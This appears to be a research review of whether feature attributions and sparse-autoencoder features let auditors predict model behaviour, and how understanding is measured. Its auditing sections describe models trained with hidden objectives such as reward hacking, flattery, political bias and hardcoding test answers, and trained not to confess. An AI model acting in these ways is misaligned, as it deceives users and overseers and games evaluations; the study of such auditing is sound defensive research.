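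The theorem concerns the worst case, but the problem also appears in neural networks trained on standard data sets, at least for small changes to a feature. When the researchers drew a curve at random from a simple one-feature family, the sign of the contribution disagreed with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tried to infer from contributions what would happen if a feature changed by up to 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case, including LIME, did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image data sets.

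The theorem applies only to someone who has nothing but the contributions. An auditor who can run the model can test one specific change to one applicant, such as a different income, with a single extra run. Finding out whether any small change to a set of features matters takes many more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect over 90 per cent of the cases where the output is sensitive, with no false alarms.

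### Which models escape?

The theorem assumes a very flexible model, but an auditor may know that the model is simpler. For example, if the hospital's model is linear, an auditor who knows the patient's age and the average age can work out age's coefficient from its contribution, and then answer any what-if question about age.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend this to GAMs, which add up one curve per feature. They prove that the usual version of SHAP recovers the exact height of each centred curve for the case being explained, even when the features are correlated. The version that fills in unknown features from similar cases does so only if the features are independent. They also ran the standard SHAP software on a GAM trained on travel data and plotted one feature's contributions for many people. The points fell almost exactly on the GAM's own curve.

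The $40,000 example involved no interactions, so knowing that a model is additive isn't enough to answer a what-if question from one case. The auditor still needs the curves, or enough charts to trace them.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, or about additive models whose curves are such trees. It becomes informative when the auditor knows a limit on the tree's depth, although a shallow tree can still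 contain interactions.

In Günther and colleagues' results, the limit on complexity therefore matters more than the absence of interactions. However, an explanation can count as "informative" without answering the auditor's particular question. They suggest that developers could disclose how simple or stable a model is, or explain a whole region around a case instead of a single point. Without such information, they consider current explanations of single predictions meaningless for auditing. That is a strong verdict, since even an uninformative explanation can rule out some models, but it gives auditors good reason to ask what kind of model they are looking at.

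An explanation can also include the missing terms. Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley values, which extend SHAP interaction values from pairs to groups of up to n features. With n = 2, the chart of the "not bad" sentence would show -1 for "not", -3 for "bad" and +6 for the pair, and a reader could work out the output for all four combinations of words. For a continuous feature, the extra terms still describe only its present value, so the reader still needs curves.

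The number of terms also grows quickly. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Software may also be unable to estimate the effects of larger groups. In a test, Bordt and von Luxburg could easily and precisely measure a pattern that depended on three features at once. They could reliably detect a pattern that depended on seven, but measuring it precisely would have taken far too many samples.

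Some methods show only part of this detail. Tsang and colleagues start with an additive explanation, add the strongest interactions one at a time, and report how closely each version fits the model near the case being explained. If the fit improves sharply when an interaction is added, the reader knows the plain sum was missing something. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead recommends assigning contributions to groups of features. It argues that contributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while grouped contributions can succeed. However, a group's contribution doesn't show which of its members mattered.

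A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. Bordt and von Luxburg found that GAMs without interactions were fairly accurate on four data sets, although some model with interactions usually did slightly better on the more complex ones.

### Can people read interaction terms?

Few researchers have tested what readers miss when feature effects do not add up. The review *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) notes that interactions among several features are often hard to visualise and understand, and calls for more advanced user studies. The available evidence is discouraging. In *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants could correctly interpret a heat map of how two features, such as age and body weight, jointly affected a prediction.

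Experts find such displays difficult too. The FINCH software draws a curve for one feature, then redraws it as the user adds others. For bicycle rentals, it might first show the number of rentals at each hour, then only on weekends, then only on winter weekends. An optional view separates winter's overall effect, which is fewer rentals all day, from its interaction with the hour, which is an extra drop in the morning and slightly more rentals in the evening. Kleinau and colleagues tried the software with five people experienced in machine learning. All five could use the basic curves, some after help, but all struggled with the optional view, which shows the distinction that an additive chart leaves out. Three eventually felt they understood it. The study is very small, and that last result measures only perceived understanding.

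Readers may also hold on to a misreading after they see a better explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* and found that they often filled gaps in an explanation with plausible assumptions about how it worked. Further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that told users why the current explanation couldn't answer their question before offering one that could. In an online study with 316 people, it made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. Adding an interaction chart beside a SHAP chart may therefore achieve little unless someone also explains what the SHAP chart can't show.

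### Understanding internal features one at a time

Input features are usually few enough for software to list some of the important pairs. An SAE's dictionary is far larger, so researchers have more reason to hope that its features don't need to be understood together. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that SAE features are interpretable only if they have a property called independent additivity. If z is the set of active features, zᵢ is one of them and e is an explanation, the property is

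$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Feature effects add up when the explanation of the features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Verbal explanations can be added by stringing them together. In the paper's example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe a big blue bouncy ball. "Not" and "bad" would not combine this way.

One argument for explanations whose features add up is that people have limited working memory. If the meaning of each feature depended on the others, a person would have to consider pairs, threes and larger groups, which are far too many to hold in mind. One SAE, for example, has 25,000 features, which form about 312 million pairs. About 65 of its features are active at a time, and even those form 2,080 pairs.

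This is a convincing argument that people need independent additivity, but it doesn't show that language models have it. The argument also assumes that any feature might interact with any other. If only a few pairs interacted strongly, a person could learn those as exceptions.

Ayonrinde and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs automatically have the property in one respect, because the activation they produce is already a sum. There is also some evidence that the parts of such sums are stable across SAEs of different sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn text into lists of numbers. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had a match in every larger SAE, the largest of which had about 131,000 features.

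These results concern the activation, but an auditor wants to know about behaviour. Features that add up in the middle of the network can strengthen or cancel one another's effects later on. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that independent additivity also lets people understand the effect of changing one feature without considering the rest, but that doesn't follow from the way an SAE rebuilds an activation.

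### How much behaviour does a sum leave unexplained?

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, directly measured whether feature effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one point in a language model. They removed a subset of them, left everything else in the activation unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They then recorded a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how much higher it scored the correct form of a verb than the wrong one. They repeated this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets.

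Next, they looked for the sum that best predicted the behaviour g(S) when the model kept only the subset S of the 16 features:

$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Each θᵢ is the fixed effect of keeping feature i, and θ₀ is the predicted behaviour when all 16 are gone. Their SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum fails to explain:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\text{average of } \bigl(g(S) - a(S)\bigr)^2}{\text{variance of } g(S)}$$

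A residual of 0.05 means the sum explains 95 per cent of the variation. For comparison, if two features affected behaviour only when both were present, like fever and cough in Model A, the residual would be one third.

The researchers fitted the sum to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128. They did this in 18 settings, combining three language models with six behaviours, including copying a name and completing a fact. They also tried adding a term for every pair of features. In a separate experiment, they studied steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

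| | Removing features (18 settings) | Combined steering |
|---|---|---|
| Typical residual of the sum | 0.015 to 0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank correlation, sum | 0.978 on average | 0.587 |
| Rank correlation, with pairs | 0.996 on average | 0.779 |

In the removal experiment, the summed effects put the subsets in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation close to 1. This was partly because of the features the SAE had learned. When Ma and colleagues divided the same part of the activation along random directions instead, the residual was higher in all 18 settings.

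Even there, sums made mistakes that would matter to an auditor. For 5 to 13 per cent of subsets, depending on the setting, they wrongly predicted whether removing the other features would raise or lower the measured behaviour. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced these errors in every setting but increased the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. Sums also tended to work less well at earlier layers, where more of the network's calculation remained. When the model Mistral completed facts, for example, the residual was 0.27 at an early layer and 0.06 at a late one.

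The effects in these sums came from hundreds of experiments on each prompt. Someone who sees only which features are active, and how strongly, doesn't know these effects. The correlation of 0.978 is therefore evidence that a good sum often exists, but not that a person could find it by reading a list of features.

In the steering experiment, Ma and colleagues used 16 published directions, each at a different layer of the Llama model. They tested 1,024 combinations of these directions and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam-style questions. The best sum of the directions' separate effects left 64 per cent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs still left 39 per cent. Someone who knew only the separate effects could easily choose a poor combination.

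The two experiments differed in several ways, so the gap may not be due to steering alone. The steering directions were spread over 16 layers, so the effect of one had to pass through later layers where others were added. The steering experiment also measured accuracy over many questions instead of a preference on one prompt. The size of the change may also matter. In the removal experiments, removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of the nine settings tested.

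## Can auditors reason about the many features active inside a language model?

The sums that Ma and colleagues used to predict a language model's behaviour came from hundreds of experiments on each prompt. An auditor who studies a model through an SAE usually starts with only a list of active features, with a label and a strength for each. Researchers have tested whether people recognise what a single feature stands for, and whether teams can uncover a hidden objective, but it is still an open question whether people can combine many features into a prediction.

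### Sixty-five features for one token

GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released SAEs for 12 successive points in the model's calculation. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists 24,576 features in the first SAE, and the others are the same size. On average, a token activates 12 features at the first point, about 65 at the ninth and 71 at the tenth. The count at the ninth point is about twice the maximum of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed.

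A sentence of 20 tokens would produce about 1,300 activations at the ninth point and about 10,000 across all 12 points. Some of these would be the same feature on different tokens, or near-copies of a feature from a neighbouring point, but an auditor would have to work out which.

An SAE with fewer active features is easier to read but describes the model less accurately. Even an auditor who could take in all 65 features would miss part of what the model uses. When Bloom replaced the model's activations at the ninth point with the SAE's sums, the model predicted text slightly worse, and its average error (the cross-entropy loss) rose from 3.3 to 3.45.

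### From a list of features to a prediction

Someone who looks up one of these features typically sees texts that strongly activate it and a short label written by a language model. For feature 8913 in the first GPT-2 dictionary, Neuronpedia gives two labels. GPT-3.5's label mentions "values and numbers" and then, more specifically, the number 65, while GPT-4o mini's mentions only the number 65. An auditor who relied on the first label might expect the feature to respond to 64 as well, but one who relied on the second would not.

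In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) designed a fuller audit report. For each feature, it lists a machine-written description, the texts that activate the feature most, and a measure of how strongly each of several models uses it. Auditors can also remove or strengthen a feature and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Wu and Che treat the descriptions only as hypotheses, because a description can be too broad or cover several unrelated meanings. They check descriptions against new examples, altered prompts and the effects of changing the feature.

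Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model will be unfairly critical of proposed AI laws. On a prompt about one such law, the SAE shows strong features labelled "AI governance", "criticism of government" and "legal text", along with about 60 weaker ones. The auditor first has to check what the labels mean, and then work out how each feature affects the answer, because a feature's strength doesn't measure its effect. The criticism feature might be active because the user's question contains criticism, or because the model is about to write some. Finally, the auditor has to combine the effects, some of which may cancel out.

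All of this concerns a single prompt. If nobody has run a prompt through the SAE, the auditor has to predict which features will be active and then work out what they will do.

### Do people recognise what a feature stands for?

People are fairly good at recognising what examples of a single feature have in common, at least with images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared single neurons with distributed directions, which combine the activity of many neurons. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the experiments successfully.

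Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine contrasting images. They chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. The images came from ImageNet, a standard research collection of photographs, and the neurons and directions came from two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

| Experiment | Single neurons | Distributed directions |
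|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% correct | 83.5% correct |
| ResNet50, with more similar contrasting images | 76.2% correct | 85.1% correct |
| VGG16, with more similar contrasting images | 77.1% correct | 81.5% correct |

Colin and colleagues changed the contrasting images after the first experiment because participants could sometimes succeed without recognising the pattern. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject the new image that showed a monkey. They think the change only partly solved this problem, but participants did better with directions than with single neurons in all three experiments, as we would expect if superposition makes single neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns.

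The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like an SAE, rewrites activations as sums of directions. For each neuron, the method learned ten directions from the images that activated it most, and the researchers tested one of them. The study therefore doesn't show how people would cope with a full dictionary, and the researchers never asked participants to consider two directions together. There is even less human evidence about language models. Colin and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a single author rated the 162 neurons and features.

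### What weaker activations add

People in the image experiments saw each direction at its strongest, but an auditor will also see features at moderate and low strengths. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the weaker activations matter. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on 50,000 images. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth of the images accounted for 31 per cent.

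One neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A label based on its strongest images would leave out the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a linear combination of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here s(x) is the predicted activation for image x, P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that the image contains concept cᵢ, and wᵢ is that concept's weight. For the skiing neuron, "ski" has a weight of 2.60, so if an image has a 90 per cent chance of containing a ski, that term adds 2.34 to the predicted activation. The explanations were short, averaging between 1.5 and 7.6 concepts depending on the network and the method.

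Oikarinen and Weng scored explanations by simulation. A separate AI model estimated the probability of each concept in new images, and the formula turned these probabilities into predicted activations. For ResNet-50, the predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best existing method that gives a neuron a single description. The researchers also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, the combinations scored 0.07.

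Several concepts therefore describe a neuron better than one concept does, but still not well. No people took part in the simulation, so it provides no evidence that a person could add the terms. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no simple explanation, and suggest applying their method to SAE features, which may be easier to describe.

An SAE feature's meaning can also change as its activation weakens. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature that responds most strongly to mentions of nuclear weapons and weakly to international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to the word "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. If each feature took four concepts to describe properly, the 65 features active on one GPT-2 token would take 260.

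### When a feature stays silent

Auditors may also draw conclusions from inactive features. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" does not activate, an auditor might conclude that the model is processing the request as harmless. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliable such inferences are. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, asked for ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new ones also activated it.

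They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. Of the features they tested, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automatic measure. But 82 of these (6 per cent) responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer.

Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so the researchers asked people to compare new texts with ones that had activated the feature, without telling them where each new text came from. The raters called 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. The features therefore seem mostly responsible for the failures.

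The 6 per cent figure may understate the problem. Tian and colleagues had excluded 79 per cent of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the features were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average.

A general feature, such as one for mathematics, can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. An auditor who checked only the mathematics feature would then miss the algebra. Auditors therefore sometimes need to read several features together even to establish what a text is about.

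Researchers can't easily tell which dictionaries are better in this respect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six common measures of SAE quality and found that two should not be used at all, partly because their scores could fall as an SAE received more training. Automatic label scores were much more stable when Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE, but a stable score can still be wrong. Chanin checked other measures against artificial data with known features, but could not check label scores this way because the artificial features have no meaning to put into words.

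### People with SAE tools

Kerrigan and colleagues observed people using SAE features to study a model that sorted news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model's SAE had 6,144 features, with eight active on each token. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs each joined a two-hour video call. After a tutorial and some practice on another model, they had 30 minutes to explore how the features related to the news model's predictions and mistakes.

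The software, SAEfarer, let the students rank features by how often the model made a particular mistake on the articles that activated them, such as classifying a technology article as business. The students found these rankings helpful but had trouble with individual features. SAEfarer showed only a few words around each activation, which were sometimes too few to show what the feature meant or whether the model had really made a mistake. A feature could also respond differently when someone copied the snippet into the test box, because the rest of the article was missing. One student liked the tool but said it would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

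SAEfarer presents features separately, and most of the students wanted to see all the features active on a text. Some also wanted to find groups of features active together, and one wanted to connect such groups with the model's predictions. These requests suggest that experienced users see a need to combine features, but not that they can do it correctly. The study reports the students' feedback but no scores for their conclusions, so it can't show how often the students were wrong. The rankings could also mislead users, because a feature may be common in misclassified articles without causing the mistakes.

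An auditing game is a stricter test because it has a right answer. One group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and teams who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's answers are scored. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found it. Wu and Che say auditors in this line of research use behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools.

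A team with such tools might find the objective from one revealing feature or by piecing together many. It might also learn nothing from the SAE and find the objective by questioning the model or searching the data. The success of three teams out of four doesn't show which of these methods they used. It is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but not that they can reason about many features. Naming an objective is also different from predicting how the model will answer a particular prompt.

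A limited literature search found no experiment in which people predicted a language model's behaviour from many internal features at once. Experiments with charts of input features can't settle the question, because participants usually saw a few features with clear meanings. Their errors are a reason to expect auditors to struggle with internal features, but they don't show how much auditors would struggle or whether training would overcome the difficulty.

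### AI agents with the same kind of tool

Sheshadri and colleagues tested SAE features on a larger scale by replacing human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another AI model judged any guess correct.

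The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The researchers then gave it one additional tool at a time. The SAE tool listed the 50 strongest features at each token of some general prompts, after another AI model had removed tokens whose features shared no theme. This tool helped little for any group of models. The best tool, which used another AI model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

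The SAE tool did help in one case, with a model trained to express scepticism about particular AI regulations. The agent identified this bias in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE, compared with 1 of 16 without extra tools. Features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the agent to question the model about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

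In another case, the agent had a useful clue but didn't follow it up. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with finding the right one among many possibilities.

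An experienced programmer might have recognised that clue immediately, which is one reason not to treat the agent's results as evidence about people. The agent could also read long lists of features without getting tired, but its investigation ended after it had written 25,000 tokens. A person has a small working memory but can spend days on an audit. The researchers also expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. AuditBench helps developers choose tools for AI auditors, but the same tools could rank differently for human auditors.

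### One telling feature

Doubts about SAEs extend beyond their labels. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs did not outperform simpler methods. In the first, which used 113 tasks such as detecting whether a name belonged to a basketball player, a classifier that used the SAE's features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE, both for detecting a concept and for making the model write about one. Peng and colleagues note that an SAE only reconstructs the model's activations, so its features can't contain more information than the activations do.

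They argue that SAEs are still powerful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Someone has to think of basketball players before building a classifier for them, while an SAE produces a long list of concepts that a researcher can search for surprises. One of their two main examples is a method that finds which concepts in news headlines predict readers' engagement. The same team developed that method, so they have an interest in the argument, but the distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones is useful for auditors, who often don't know what fault they are looking for.

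The AI regulation case supports this argument, because the SAE suggested a topic and ordinary questions then confirmed the bias. Wu and Che obtained stronger results with planted objectives. They trained a shared dictionary on several reference models, then trained a second one on the part of a new model's activations that the shared dictionary could not reconstruct. They planted three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in versions of two models. In all six cases, a feature for the planted objective ranked first, and an intervention stopped the behaviour completely. An ordinary SAE trained on one of the two models did not find the objectives in this way.

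In this kind of search, an auditor needs only one good lead, which they can then test by experiment. A misleading label wastes some time, but the experiment should expose it. When a prediction combines 65 features, however, several wrong labels could affect the total without anyone noticing.

The search may work less well for faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. If a harmful answer results from many ordinary features acting together, there may be no single feature that reveals the problem. Even well-labelled features sometimes fail to activate when they should, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has only weak evidence that the model is safe.

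## How can understanding be measured rather than felt?

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation helped them understand a model, because the question is quick and easy to ask. The answers measure perceived understanding, which can be high in people who can't predict what the model will do. To measure actual understanding, researchers have to give people a task that requires it, and every such task has its own weaknesses.

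### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported that people overestimate how well they understand everyday things, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then explained step by step in writing how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

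*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An auditor who knows how to read a waterfall plot might likewise feel they know how the model works.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP. Participants acted as private lenders and explored a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to its contribution to the predicted risk of default. They then explained in writing how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions and saw how many they had got right. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video. Another 107 worked alone online and also saw predictions without explanations at the start.

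| Average rating | Supervised | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers on the eight questions and the others averaged 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Among people who worked alone, neither writing an explanation nor answering the questions lowered the ratings significantly. Their ratings fell only when they saw their results, and ended up lower than before they had seen any explanations. An auditor who makes predictions but never checks them could therefore stay overconfident.

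The fall in ratings doesn't show how much people had learned from SHAP. Nobody answered the questions without having seen explanations, and most people would rate themselves lower after a poor result. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) also found that explaining something unrelated can expose the illusion of understanding. People may therefore have lowered their ratings because they felt more modest in general, rather than because they had noticed a particular gap in what they knew.

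### When do ratings match performance?

Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate, again from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers in counterfactual simulation. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for film reviews, and between -2.6 and +5.3 for the census data. These ranges don't rule out a useful link, since 5 points for each step would add up to a large difference across the scale. But the students gave some of their highest ratings to the Composite explanations, which raised accuracy on the census data by only 0.3 points.

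Baer and colleagues found that when the heatmap marked exactly the right part of the line, people's ratings of the explanations had correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with their own accuracy. When only 85 per cent of the heatmap was in the right place, most of the correlations were close to zero, although accuracy still varied widely. In the group with the worst heatmaps, 37 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the group with perfect ones. Auditors usually can't check how accurate an explanation is, so they can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

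The house-price experiments by Collaris and colleagues had the opposite result. People who found a chart more informative also answered more questions correctly. However, they rated each chart after answering the questions about it, so they may have judged it by how well they had coped.

The kind of question may also explain the difference. Most of the house-price questions, like those in the survey by Kaur and colleagues, could be answered from the chart. Hase and Bansal, like Baer and colleagues, instead asked people to predict a model's answers. People may be better at judging whether they have found an answer in a chart than whether they can predict a model.

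### Is predicting the model the right task?

Even a test with right answers may not show how people will use an explanation at work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared a prediction test with a real decision in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. In both tasks, people saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It explained its answer by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

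In the prediction test, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62 per cent of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. In the decision task, other people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with help from the AI's recommendations and explanations. This time 63 per cent preferred the explanations that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time with similar meals and 48 per cent of the time with ingredients.

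The prediction test therefore did not detect a difference that mattered in the decision task, and people preferred the explanation that left them more likely to accept a mistake. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that checking a list of ingredients takes effort that people avoid when they can just accept a recommendation. In a prediction test, people have to pay attention to the explanation.

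Neither explanation was a sum of features. Predicting what a model will do is a larger part of an auditor's task than a dieter's, so prediction tests are more realistic for auditors. But auditors must also notice when a model is wrong, which a prediction test alone doesn't measure.

Asking people to think aloud can also distort the results. When 11 people talked through the decision task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made the participants consider the explanations more carefully. The students who thought aloud for Bin Rawshan and colleagues may likewise have weighed the bars more carefully than they would have in silence.

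### Five measures

| Measure | How someone can do well without understanding | How someone can do badly despite understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Guess the true answer, or read the output off the explanation | Forget the practice cases |
| Counterfactual simulation | Repeat the model's original answer | Lack information about the change |
| Stating the rule | Use a vague word that the markers accept | Be unable to put the rule into words |
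| Detecting errors | Reject everything, or rely on knowledge of the subject | Not know the right answer |
| Loss in value | Choose safe, middling answers | Make one very costly mistake |

**Forward simulation**, in which people predict a model's output, is easy to spoil because some explanations reveal that output. Hase and Bansal note that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explanation and prediction. Using separate cases avoids this problem but makes the test depend on memory, and some of their students had trouble remembering what they had learned.

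Scores on **counterfactual simulation** depend heavily on which changes the researchers choose. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions after seeing its answer to the original. Without explanations, they were right 82 per cent of the time when the alteration replaced a word like "all" with a word like "some", but only 36 per cent of the time when it reversed an assumption in the question. People can often succeed on small changes by predicting that the answer will stay the same. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing changes that altered the model's answer half the time.

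**Stating the rule** seems to be a more direct test of understanding than prediction, but the two don't always agree. In Baer and colleagues' group with perfect heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the AI's answers correctly, but only 12 of them could say that the AI looked for a bump or a dip. Another 9 described a wrong rule, and 2 described none. In the group with 85 per cent overlap, 17 people stated the rule correctly, but 9 of them scored below 80 per cent on prediction. Marking written answers also takes judgment, and the two markers initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

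**Detecting errors** is closest to what auditors do. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested whether explanations in words helped people diagnose the limitations of a system that answers questions about images, and found that people had difficulty even in a simple case. A test of error detection must also include cases in which the model is right, because otherwise someone who rejects every answer would get full marks. Buçinca and colleagues included such cases, and people judged 78 per cent of them correctly when the explanation showed similar meals and 81 per cent when it showed ingredients.

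**Loss in value** measures how costly a wrong prediction is instead of only counting it as wrong. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues proposed it for AI systems that choose between actions, in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024):

$$\text{loss} = V(\text{action the AI chose}) - V(\text{action the person predicted})$$

V is the AI's own estimate of an action's value. In a board game, this can be the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. In one position, the best move had a value of 0.2118 and the next best 0.2009, so a person who predicted the next best lost only 0.0109. In another position, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011, so a person who made the same mistake lost 0.0427, about four times as much. Right-or-wrong scoring would give both mistakes the same score.

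In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) used the measure with 69 people who predicted 17 moves by an AI playing an extended form of tic-tac-toe. Half saw one version of the AI's explanations and half saw another. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a noticeable difference between the groups on one move, while loss in value showed differences on six. The researchers found these differences by looking at charts, and a finer measure will also pick up more differences due to chance.

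One version of the explanations listed the AI's top five options for its previous move, and over a third of the people who saw the list said it was useful. The list was a good guide while the game continued as before, but when the game changed direction, people kept choosing from the old list and did worse than people who had never seen it.

Loss in value depends on what the AI values, which may not be what matters to the people affected. Suppose a bank's model approves applicants who score 50 or more, and one applicant scores 49. An auditor who predicts a score of 50 is off by only one point but wrongly expects the applicant to get the loan.

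### Can language models replace the participants?

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth gave their test to two language models as well as to people. Both the people and the models predicted the answers to altered questions, first without and then with the target model's explanation of its original answer.

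The human participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The weaker language model gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. A developer who tested explanations only on these models would have expected a much larger benefit than the participants got.

The comparison is not exact, because the language models' averages include explanations from two models besides GPT-4. The language models also seem to have been able to decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from guessing more often. The questions that both groups answered give more direct evidence. On these, the language model gave the same answer as people 60 per cent of the time without explanations and 59 per cent with them. If both had answered yes or no by tossing a coin, they would have agreed about half the time.

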